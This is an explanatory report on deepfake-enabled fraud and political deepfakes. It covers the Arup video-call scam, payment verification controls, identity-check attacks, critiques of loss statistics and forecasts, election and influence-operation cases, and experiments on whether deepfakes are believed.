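The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, began in January 2024, when an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office. The email invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong Government. The employee had doubts but joined the call, and grew less suspicious after seeing what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, China Daily (2024) reported.

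Every participant in the video conference was fake except the victim, an employee. A police superintendent said the criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used the recordings to imitate their voices, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fake chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five local bank accounts, according to the police account in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

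The police concluded that the criminals had recorded the video in advance, so the people on the screen could not respond to the employee, although the case is often retold as a live meeting with several deepfaked participants. After the meeting the criminals sent further instructions by instant message. They also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, though it is unclear from the police account whether any of those calls were live. Making the recording was much easier than converting several faces and voices in real time, but an unexpected question to any of the supposed colleagues would probably have exposed it.

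The deepfake still seems to have made a difference. The email alone had left the employee suspicious, and the video eased that suspicion enough for the fraud to proceed. Few published cases allow a comparison between what a cruder method achieved and what the deepfake added. But the video was only one part of a longer deception, and someone could have called London to check the request before any of the 15 transfers, which averaged HK$13 million each.

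Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam* reports Arup's statement that the criminals had not compromised its internal systems. Arup declined to give details during the police investigation, so outsiders can't tell which approvals the payments needed. Rob Greig, the company's chief information officer, suggested the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*.

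Cases like Arup's were rare in Hong Kong at the time. In June 2024 the city's security chief counted three deepfake video cases since the start of 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. In the third, in May 2024, another multinational company lost HK$4 million after an employee met a fake chief financial officer.

### Controls that do not depend on spotting the fake

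If an employee hangs up and calls the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, the real officer answers, however convincing the clone was. The number must not come from the suspicious message, which may well include one.

A call-back rule reduces the advantage a fraudster gains from a better fake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee believes a crude impersonation 50 percent of the time and a cloned voice 80 percent of the time. Without controls, those are the fraudster's success rates. Now suppose the company requires a call back before any large payment, staff follow the rule 95 percent of the time, and the call always exposes the fraud. The success rate falls to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 percent for the crude version and 0.05 × 80 = 4 percent for the clone. This example illustrates why a company gains more from getting staff to follow the rule than from training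 them to hear a clone. In the listening tests described earlier, training rarely added more than a few points.

A second approver also helps, provided that person checks independently. Police said the criminals in the Arup case had also told other employees to attend the meeting. An approver who attended the same fake meeting may simply agree with the first victim. The second approver should confirm the request with its supposed sender and check that the account belongs to the stated recipient.

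IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's public body for investor education, republished police advice that mixes both kinds of defense. The police suggest asking a caller to make particular gestures, or speaking another language to see how the caller reacts. These tests would have exposed Arup's pre-recorded video but become less useful as live face swaps improve. The police also recommend agreeing on a secret code word in advance and verifying transfers through several channels, which work even against a perfect fake as long as the code word stays secret.

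Calling back to verify a request can fail. A criminal who has taken over someone's phone number can answer the call, although only 971 people reported this kind of takeover, known as SIM swapping, to IC3 in 2025, compared with 24,768 complaints of business email compromise. An employee can also obey a supposed boss who demands secrecy and skip the call, so the rule should cover requests from the boss too.

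Individuals rarely have such rules. Gallup interviewed an accountant whose employer requires a colleague to confirm by phone before a wire transfer goes out, but she lost her own money through a fraudulent advertisement on social media.

### Investment advertisements with fake celebrities

Fraudsters also broadcast fake videos in which celebrities, business leaders or other trusted figures seem to recommend an investment, to find people willing to respond. The FBI describes "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices in this way, on social media or in video calls. Unlike an employee with a company directory, someone who sees such an advertisement can't telephone the celebrity to check.

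The rest of the fraud doesn't depend on a celebrity. The criminals usually move the conversation to a messaging service and introduce the victim to people who pose as experienced traders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits, and the criminals may offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

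The invented profits probably persuade victims more than the advertisement does, since they can watch their balance grow. The advertisement mainly brings in more people at low cost. About 1,600 people complained to IC3 about investment clubs in 2025 and reported losing $160 million, or roughly $100,000 each. The FBI does not say how many of them had seen a fake celebrity.

The platform that sells the advertising is in the best position to stop these frauds early. A woman who lost money through an advertisement for children's clothing told Gallup she had assumed Facebook vetted its sponsored posts. Investors can check whether a regulator has registered the firm, a check that works whether or not the celebrity's recommendation is real.

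### Attacks on remote identity checks

Criminals also use synthetic media to fool companies' software. Banks typically ask people opening an account online for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software compares the faces and may check that a live person is in front of the camera. An attacker can forge the document, generate a face to match it, or feed prepared video into the system in place of the live camera feed.

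FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, issued an alert about deepfake fraud in November 2024. From 2023 onward, banks and other financial institutions had sent it more reports of suspected deepfakes. Many described altered or generated images on driver's licenses and passports, which criminals sometimes combined with stolen personal details. Some criminals had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds. A false identity can therefore help criminals collect the money from a payment fraud even if they didn't use a fake voice to commit it.

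FinCEN gave no figure for the increase. The reports record suspicions, and institutions could report only fakes they noticed, often when they re-reviewed an account. FinCEN also uses "deepfake" for synthetic text and generated faces of people who do not exist. Many of these forged documents are synthetic media but not deepfakes in the narrower sense.

The alert recommends live checks that require the customer to respond by audio or video, and it warns that criminals may claim repeated technical trouble to avoid them. Another warning sign is software that plays prepared video through a virtual webcam. Some other signs don't depend on the image, such as access from an unexpected location, many similar accounts acting together, or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. Banks can use these to catch a fraudulent account even when its photograph is flawless.

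The one case of this kind detected in Hong Kong involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost. In August 2023 police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans.

Fraudsters also use deepfakes in online job interviews. The FBI describes interviews in which an applicant's lips don't quite match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. The usual aim is to get access to the employer's computer network, so the reported losses from AI-related employment fraud, almost $13 million in 2025, are probably a poor measure of the damage to employers.

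### People still run the scams

The best evidence about organized groups suggests that they use AI to help their workers rather than replace them. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use victims of human trafficking as forced labor. These enterprises would have less reason to hold people captive if software could run a months-long deception on its own.

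AI tools reduce the work each deception requires. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations, and romance scammers use it to write profiles and scripts. This lets a worker with poor English write fluently to many targets. Voice cloning and face swapping are useful at particular moments, such as when a target asks for a call. The fraud against Arup followed this pattern, with ordinary messages before and after one prepared video.

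This evidence is partly illustrative, since the FBI's descriptions appear under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams" and the agency does not say how many operators use each tool. Its account also implies that deepfakes are only part of what AI contributes to fraud, and perhaps a smaller part than text.

### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) did not record references to AI before 2025, so its 2024 report can't show how much of that year's $16.6 billion in losses involved deepfakes. For 2025 it counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, 2.2 percent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion lost.

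| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
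| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses, far more than the crimes people most associate with voice cloning. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims a little over $5 million. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 percent of the losses.

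IC3 applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so these figures do not measure deepfake fraud. They would include a complaint about an email that a chatbot wrote, or about a fake "AI-powered" trading platform even if the criminals used no AI. They also leave out victims who didn't realize AI was involved, didn't mention it, or never complained.

The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and says this shows that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The comparison can't show that, because the gap would be just as large if most investment scammers had not used AI. Investigators would need to examine a sample of cases to tell which explanation is right.

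### Gallup's 12 percent

Gallup avoided the problem of unreported crimes by asking a representative sample. It surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026, and about 6 percent said a scammer had personally deceived them out of money in 2025. That corresponds to about 15 million people. To estimate the total loss, Gallup multiplied the share of victims by the adult population and the average loss:

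0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The average depends heavily on a few very large losses, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Each person described only the most expensive scam in their household, which would tend to make the total too low. Faulty memory could make it too high or too low.

Gallup also asked about the features of each scam. Of the 472 scams that respondents reported for their households, 12 percent, or about 57, were said to have included AI or a deepfake. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share could be roughly 9 to 15 percent. The answers are victims' own judgments, and Gallup notes that AI can be hard to detect.

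Gallup did not report whether AI scams cost as much on average as other scams, so 12 percent of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, is not a reliable estimate of Americans' losses to AI scams. The median scam in the survey cost $500 and the mean was $5,578, so a few victims lost most of the money.

AI scams can be a small share of fraud cases but a large share of the losses. In a hypothetical group of 100 scams that cost $5,578 on average, or $557,800 in all, 12 involve AI. If each of the 12 cost $500, they account for $6,000, about 1 percent of the money. If one of them was an investment fraud that took $200,000 and the other 11 cost $500 each, they account for $205,500, or 37 percent. In Hong Kong, police handled 13,097 reports of online fraud between January and May 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, and two of them were deepfake scams against companies. Those two cost HK$204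 million. All online fraud in the same months of 2023 cost HK$1.61 billion.

Even a correct figure for losses in scams that included AI would contain money that victims would have lost without it.

The survey also helps in judging attempts to scale up the FBI's numbers. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that the true cost in 2025 was $148.2 billion for online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times what the FBI recorded, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor. The same doubts about the AI label therefore apply to it, and it assumes that victims report AI scams as often as other crimes.

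A single multiplier is also likely to be too large for expensive scams. Gallup found that victims reported 3 percent of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, but 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more. These larger scams account for most of the money lost, and a 20 percent reporting rate implies a multiplier of about 5.

### Where the $40 billion comes from

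The Center for Financial Services at the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach" $40 billion a year in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Many articles and sales pages use this figure to warn that deepfakes will cost the country $40 billion a year.

The starting figure in Deloitte's forecast covers far more than AI fraud. It is close to the $12.5 billion that IC3 recorded for all internet crime in 2023, and Deloitte built the forecast on 26 types of fraud that IC3 tracks. Its staff scored each type on how much generative AI might increase it, then used past trends and professional judgment to assign growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. These rates are assumptions and do not draw on any measurement of AI fraud. Headlines usually omit the conservative scenario, which gives about $22 billion,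 according to Biometric Update.

Deloitte's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The firm describes the rise as 32 percent a year, but four years of growth at that rate would turn $12.3 billion into $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take about 34 percent a year.

| Year | All losses reported to IC3 | Deloitte's starting figure growing 32% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
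| 2021 | $6.9 billion | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.2 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| 2026 | | $28.3 billion |
| 2027 | | $37.3 billion |

The forecast looks very accurate so far, but this is weak evidence that deepfake fraud is growing as predicted. Reported losses grew faster before the forecast began, by about 44 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, when cheap cloning tools were only starting to appear. A forecaster could have reached $40 billion by extending that trend at a lower rate, without considering generative AI. Complaints that mention AI account for 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses in 2025.

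One of Deloitte's narrower predictions fits recorded losses much less well. In its aggressive scenario, email fraud that uses generative AI could cost $11.5 billion by 2027. All business email compromise cost $3.0 billion in 2025, and losses in the complaints that mentioned AI were $30 million. Even if victims failed to notice AI in most cases, total losses from business email compromise would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's figure.

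Deloitte also describes deepfakes as containing a "self-learning" system that constantly updates its ability to fool detectors. This seems to be a garbled account of GAN training, in which the generator learns to fool a discriminator network, not a bank's detection software. A fake doesn't keep improving after it is made.

### Percentage rises and surveys of suspicion

Companies that sell detection software often repeat the forecast in a stronger form. DuckDuckGoose's *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime* claims that "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is growing 32 percent a year from $12.3 billion in 2023, but that starting figure covers all kinds of internet fraud. The same page reports a 700 percent increase in deepfake attacks on financial technology companies in 2023, a number Deloitte had also cited. That could mean an increase from 1 attack to 8 or from 10,000 to 80,000, so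 we can't estimate the damage without the starting number. A detection company may also find more attacks because it gained customers or improved its software.

The page's next claim is that 25.9 percent of financial institutions have "already experienced deepfake fraud", but the explanation beneath it refers to organizations that reported at least one deepfake-driven incident. An incident can be a failed attempt or a call that somebody found suspicious. Large organizations receive many fraudulent calls, so a count of those with at least one suspected incident mostly measures how many calls they get and how alert their staff are.

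Surveys of the public are weak evidence of how common deepfake calls are. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,614 US adults commissioned by Truecaller, which makes a caller identification app. In it, 29.7 percent said they had received a deepfake voice call impersonating a relative, a celebrity or a public figure. Recipients usually had no way to confirm that the voice was fake, and listeners in experiments often mistake real voices for synthetic ones.

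The survey also found that 24.8 percent had lost money, apparently to scam calls and texts in a single year. Gallup found that 6 percent had personally been victims of any kind of scam in 2025, and 24 percent had been at some point in their adult lives. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between the annual figures. Gallup's 6 percent is the better guide to how many Americans lose money to scammers each year, because Gallup drew its respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling and asked them to exclude identity theft and card fraud unless someone had personally deceived them.

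## Deepfakes in elections and state influence operations

A political deepfake usually has to reach thousands of people in public, where the person depicted can respond to it, whereas fraud can succeed by deceiving one person.

### Where political fakes stop

Someone makes a deepfake and posts it, often from an anonymous account or a partisan page. If enough users share it, the person depicted denies it, fact-checkers trace the footage, and the platform may delete the post. Journalists then report on the fake, sometimes to a much larger audience than saw the original post.

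Most election fakes don't seem to be shared widely. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), by Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Nobody knows how many fakes people posted during those campaigns, because clips that few people see are rarely recorded, but since free image generators were available, the total was probably far above 27.

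Stockwell also found that the people who saw the viral fakes mostly already held the political views the fakes promoted, and found no evidence that the fakes had changed an election result. His count covers only material that spread in public, so it would not include a cloned voice shared in a private messaging group.

### Why a campaign may prefer a cheapfake

A campaign can mislead people by slowing a clip, cutting a sentence in half or putting a false caption on an old photograph. These cheapfakes have three advantages over deepfakes, although the first is shrinking.

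In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated that each deceptive item on their list would have cost a few hundred dollars at most to make without AI, for an hour or two with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. AI therefore saved the makers little. The tools have since become cheaper and better, so AI's advantage has grown, especially for scenes that nobody ever filmed.

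Being caught trimming a speech is also less damaging than being caught inventing an event with a deepfake, because the person responsible can still argue about context. U.S. law adds to this difference. More than 30 states had passed rules on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and a misleading cut made with ordinary software usually falls outside them.

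Extra realism gains little among people who already dislike a candidate, because they need little proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clip reaches 80,000 opponents of a candidate and 20,000 undecided voters. A crude version convinces 90 percent of the opponents and 10 percent of the undecided, or 74,000 people. A flawless deepfake convinces 92 percent of the opponents and 20 percent of the undecided, or 77,600 people. The deepfake convinces twice as many undecided voters but only about 5 percent more people in total, and nearly half of those additional people are opponents who won't change their vote.

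Much of the deception in 2024, like the slowed Pelosi video of 2019, was made without generative AI. PolitiFact found that bad actors still relied mainly on misrepresented and staged imagery. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election and found generative AI in about 6 percent of them.

### What the 2024 counts measured

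Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 reported uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters. Journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present the news so that the government could not identify them.

The list was incomplete and contained errors, such as marking a video with a hired actor as AI. Because WIRED relied largely on press reports, the list probably also overstated the share of striking or novel cases. These problems weaken any claim about how common deepfakes were, but they matter less for the argument about cost, which depends only on what each known fake would have taken to make by hand.

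Nick Clegg, Meta's policy chief, wrote in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on Meta's platforms around that year's major elections. The true share may be higher, because fact-checkers choose what to check and can miss a good fake. But it would have to be many times higher for AI to be the main source of false political content on those platforms.

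### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and confused voters soon contacted her.

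Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a magician, who made it in under 20 minutes with a commercial cloning service. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

The debunking and press coverage reached far more people than the fake Biden call itself. Biden was not on the ballot and won easily through write-in votes. The American Prospect (2026) judged that the call had limited impact, which seems right for the result, though nobody established how many recipients stayed home. A human mimic could have recorded the same message, and the false caller ID, a technique that predates AI, helped make the call convincing. The voice clone's main effect was on regulation. Within weeks, the Federal Communications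 Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices.

### Fake withdrawals in 2025

The robocall gave people a false reason not to vote, without asking them to change their opinion of Biden. Two of the clearest deepfakes of 2025 did something similar by announcing that a candidate had quit. People need to believe such lies for only a few hours, so the makers can release them when there is little time left for a denial.

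On the eve of the Buenos Aires city legislative election of 18 May, accounts on X spread a video in which former president Mauricio Macri appeared to say that his party was withdrawing its lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and backing Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri and Lospennato denied it, and the city's electoral court ordered X to remove the material. Adorni came first with about 30 percent of the vote, ahead of Leandro Santoro with 27 and Lospennato with 16.

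Lospennato almost certainly finished too far behind for the fake to have cost her first place. But Adorni beat Santoro by under three points, and some of Lospennato's voters may have moved to Adorni because of the video. No published data can separate them from voters who had already decided to switch. Seats were allocated in proportion to votes, so coming first mattered less than it would in a race for mayor.

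The Irish fake appeared a few days before the presidential election of 24 October. It imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, announcing that she was leaving the race. Connolly condemned it and Meta took it down. She won with 63 percent of the vote, so the video did not change the outcome. It was probably also harder to believe than the Argentine one, since the withdrawal of a front-runner would have dominated every real news program in the country.

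Karol Nawrocki won Poland's presidential election, held in May and June 2025, by less than two points, so even a small effect could have mattered. Researchers traced some of the false material about the election to Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that puts the logos of news outlets and public bodies on invented reports. Some of its posts warned Poles of attacks around the vote. The campaign has sometimes used cloned voices, but its deception relied mostly on the borrowed logos, and no deepfake is known to have had a measurable effect on the Polish result.

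Two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, someone released a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote. His party narrowly lost, and many commentators soon blamed the deepfake. In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik objected that this explanation overlooked other reasons for the defeat, including voters' low trust in institutions and the Slovak politicians who had long spread similar stories.

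### The 2026 US midterms

In 2024, American campaigns feared that voters and reporters would punish them for using AI. According to PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that campaigns were still wary. That wariness largely disappeared within months. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools at work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

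The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The table gives its three counts for 2026, followed by a post-election figure from the fact-checking organization Poynter, as reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

| Published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from Republican-aligned sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
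|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | at least $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |
| 12 November | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The 90 percent in the last row refers to ads, not money. The Republican share of the money was probably at least as large, since in October Republicans accounted for 88 percent of the money and 81 percent of the ads. Republicans were also outspending Democrats in general, but by much less. They accounted for 58 percent of spending on Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, according to figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

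Republicans told reporters that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). In Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, gave another reason for the party's use of AI ads. He said Republican voters are less likely to object to AI in an ad because their leaders have praised it.

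AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* gives an updated projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the cycle, so even $187 million for AI ads is only 1.6 percent of the total. The count misses AI that viewers can't detect, but three times that amount would still be under 5 percent. Viewers in a few contested states saw far more of these ads than that average suggests.

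#### Open use and deception

The 220 ads range from harmless to plainly deceptive. Some use AI in place of stock footage, such as a handshake. Others are cartoons that no adult would mistake for a recording. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes an ad from Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, that shows his rival shoveling money into a furnace and inflating a hot-air balloon with his breath. Another, supporting Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, shows his challenger abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. Both of these ads are deepfakes that work as caricature.

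Synthetic media becomes deceptive when it would give a viewer a false belief about what happened. The same Axios article reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. No opponent appears in the ad and nobody says anything false, but it misleads viewers about a fact more directly than the balloon does.

The ad in which an AI James Talarico writes in a Bible is harder to classify. Rogelberg calls its monologue fabricated, but Dale Leal reported that the words came from real remarks. If Leal is right, the ad invents the scene but represents Talarico's opinions partly accurately, and viewers could not tell from an "AI-generated" label which part to believe. Talarico responded that the ads were "lying about a candidate in this race".

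The share of ads with a disclaimer is therefore a poor measure of honesty, since an unlabeled handshake may mislead nobody and viewers can miss the small type on a labeled forgery. In September, Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that the 69 percent of ads without a disclaimer received 78 percent of the spending, or about $550,000 for each unlabeled ad and $350,000 for each labeled one. Sponsors may have avoided labels on the ads they valued most, or the biggest sponsors may have been buying time in states with no disclosure rule. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws, and Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found that undisclosed ads continued despite those laws.

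A watermark embedded in an image can sometimes show that it was AI-generated even when it has no label. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female version of Talarico. PolitiFact checked it with Google's Gemini, which identified most or all of the image as made with Google's AI, presumably by detecting the company's watermark.

In a poll that Greenwood reports, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84 percent objected even to an AI voice that imitates the campaign's own candidate. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats tried to take advantage of this by mostly avoiding AI ads and presenting the Republican ones as proof that Republicans could not be trusted.

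#### What the results can and cannot show

After the vote, the columnist Jerry Seib argued that negative ads had lost much of their power and had backfired in some races (quoted in Political Wire's *Do Attack Ads Work Anymore?*, 2026). If he is right, the Democrats' bet may have succeeded. But Seib was writing about attack ads in general, most of which involved no AI, and his evidence is that heavily attacked candidates did well, though they might have done better without the attacks.

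The primary results reveal little about whether AI ads work. Massie lost in May, and Brad Raffensperger, who had run several AI ads against his rivals for governor of Georgia, failed to reach the runoff. But Massie was facing a challenger endorsed by Trump in a primary that cost $33 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2026), and that could explain his defeat whether or not the foxhole spot won him any votes.

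The same problem affects the general election. In the Texas Senate race, which produced the most discussed deepfakes of the year, supporters of Ken Paxton accounted for about 73 percent of the $96 million spent in the two weeks to 11 October. Comparing the result with the polls would measure the combined effect of that spending, the candidates and the national mood.

Polls are also too blunt to find the effect. Suppose an AI ad moved half a percentage point of voters, which would matter in a close race. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Bringing that margin down to half a point takes roughly

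1.96² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 38,400 people

and even then the pollster would know only that opinion had moved, not why. Isolating the ad takes a randomized experiment.

### Fake faces on fake accounts

Governments began using synthetic faces years before most election campaigns did, as profile pictures for fake accounts. If an operator steals a real person's photo, a reverse image search may find the original and expose the account. A portrait generated by a GAN such as StyleGAN is free and has no original to find.

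In December 2019, Facebook removed an early large example of a network that used GAN-generated faces. It linked the network's hundreds of accounts to the Epoch Media Group, a US-based publisher, and not to a state. In September 2020, it removed accounts connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which was behind much of the Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The accounts promoted Peace Data, a supposed left-wing news site whose invented editors had GAN-generated faces. The site also hired freelance writers, who didn't know whom they were working for.

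GAN-generated profile pictures soon became routine in influence operations. Meta said in December 2022 that more than two-thirds of the deceptive networks it had removed that year included accounts whose pictures were probably made by a GAN. Such pictures were rare among ordinary accounts. Yang, Singh and Menczer, who described the fixed eye position that gives these faces away, estimated that at least 0.021 to 0.044 percent of Twitter accounts used them, or around 10,000 accounts active each day.

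GAN-generated profile portraits are not deepfakes, because they don't depict real people. They made accounts slightly harder to expose, at least until investigators learned to check the eyes, but they did not attract an audience. The Peace Data accounts and pages had about 14,000 followers when Facebook removed them, and those followers came for the site's articles, which were written by people.

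### The Zelensky surrender video

The best-known deepfake by a party to a war failed the day it appeared. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. The message also ran in the channel's on-screen news ticker, and copies spread on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte.

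The deepfake of Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender was poorly made. His head looked too big for his body, which hardly moved, and his voice sounded wrong. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. Zelensky quickly responded with a real video, and Meta, YouTube and Twitter removed copies of the fake. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

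A more convincing fake of Zelensky might still have failed, because soldiers get orders through a chain of command and he was appearing on video every day, so he could deny it easily and credibly. The hackers' access to a real broadcaster was probably more valuable than the deepfake itself. A convincing video of a little-known officer, sent privately to one cut-off unit, would have been harder to refute.

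### What US intelligence found in 2024

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that US officials declassified findings before the 2024 election on foreign operations that were experimenting with AI. In September 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign power. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites. Officials called AI "a malign influence accelerant" but said it had not yet revolutionized such operations. They said that foreign governments would get more from AI only if they got around the restrictions in commercial tools or built good models of their own, and then found a way to distribute the results.

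The Russian fakes that drew the most attention that autumn were staged. In one, an actress claimed that Kamala Harris had left her paralyzed in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. In another, a man appeared to tear up mail ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials exposed the second within hours because the envelopes and ballots were not genuine. The agencies attributed both to Russian influence actors.

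A deepfake would have added little to either video. The accident story needed an unknown woman who could cry on camera, and the ballot video needed a pair of hands. Actors supplied both, so the videos contained no traces of AI generation for a detector to find. The Harris clip also shows how unreliable incident counts can be, since an observer who expects AI may record a staged video as a deepfake.

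### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

OpenAI can see part of an operation that other investigators can't, because it has the operators' requests to ChatGPT. In October 2026 it reported banning accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Both campaigns mixed AI with older methods.

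The Russian operators had set up a research center in Latin America as a front. Its local staff apparently did not know its purpose, much like the freelancers Peace Data had hired. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents and presented them as leaks. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them, so this campaign got further than most. It did so through forged documents and a plausible institution, and cloned voices and swapped faces seem to have played no part.

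The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, counting republications. Its AI-written comments on social media attracted little notice. An editor who accepts articles by email doesn't need to see the writer's face, so the operators had no need for a deepfake. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which covers only work done with its tools, so the company would have had no direct record if either group made videos with software on its own computers.

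## Whether political deepfakes persuade people or make them doubt what is real

Randomized experiments can show how a political deepfake affects viewers, as long as researchers distinguish three possible effects. Suppose a fake video shows a senator taking a bribe. Viewers may believe the senator took the money. They may like the senator less, whether or not they believe it. They may also trust the next genuine recording less. In several experiments, one of these effects appeared without the others.

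### Believing the false event

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), tested whether video is unusually convincing by presenting the same false scandal in several forms. In autumn 2020 they hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for president, and made deepfakes of Warren in invented scandals. Their 5,724 American participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real campaign stories. Some feeds also included a deepfake, while others included the same scandal as audio or a text headline, a comedy sketch with the undisguised impersonator, a real attack ad, or nothing extra.

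The deepfake and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). In an earlier version of the paper, described by Nieman Lab, the deepfake deceived 47 percent and 30 percent judged even the sketch to be real, so some people would probably have accepted almost anything.

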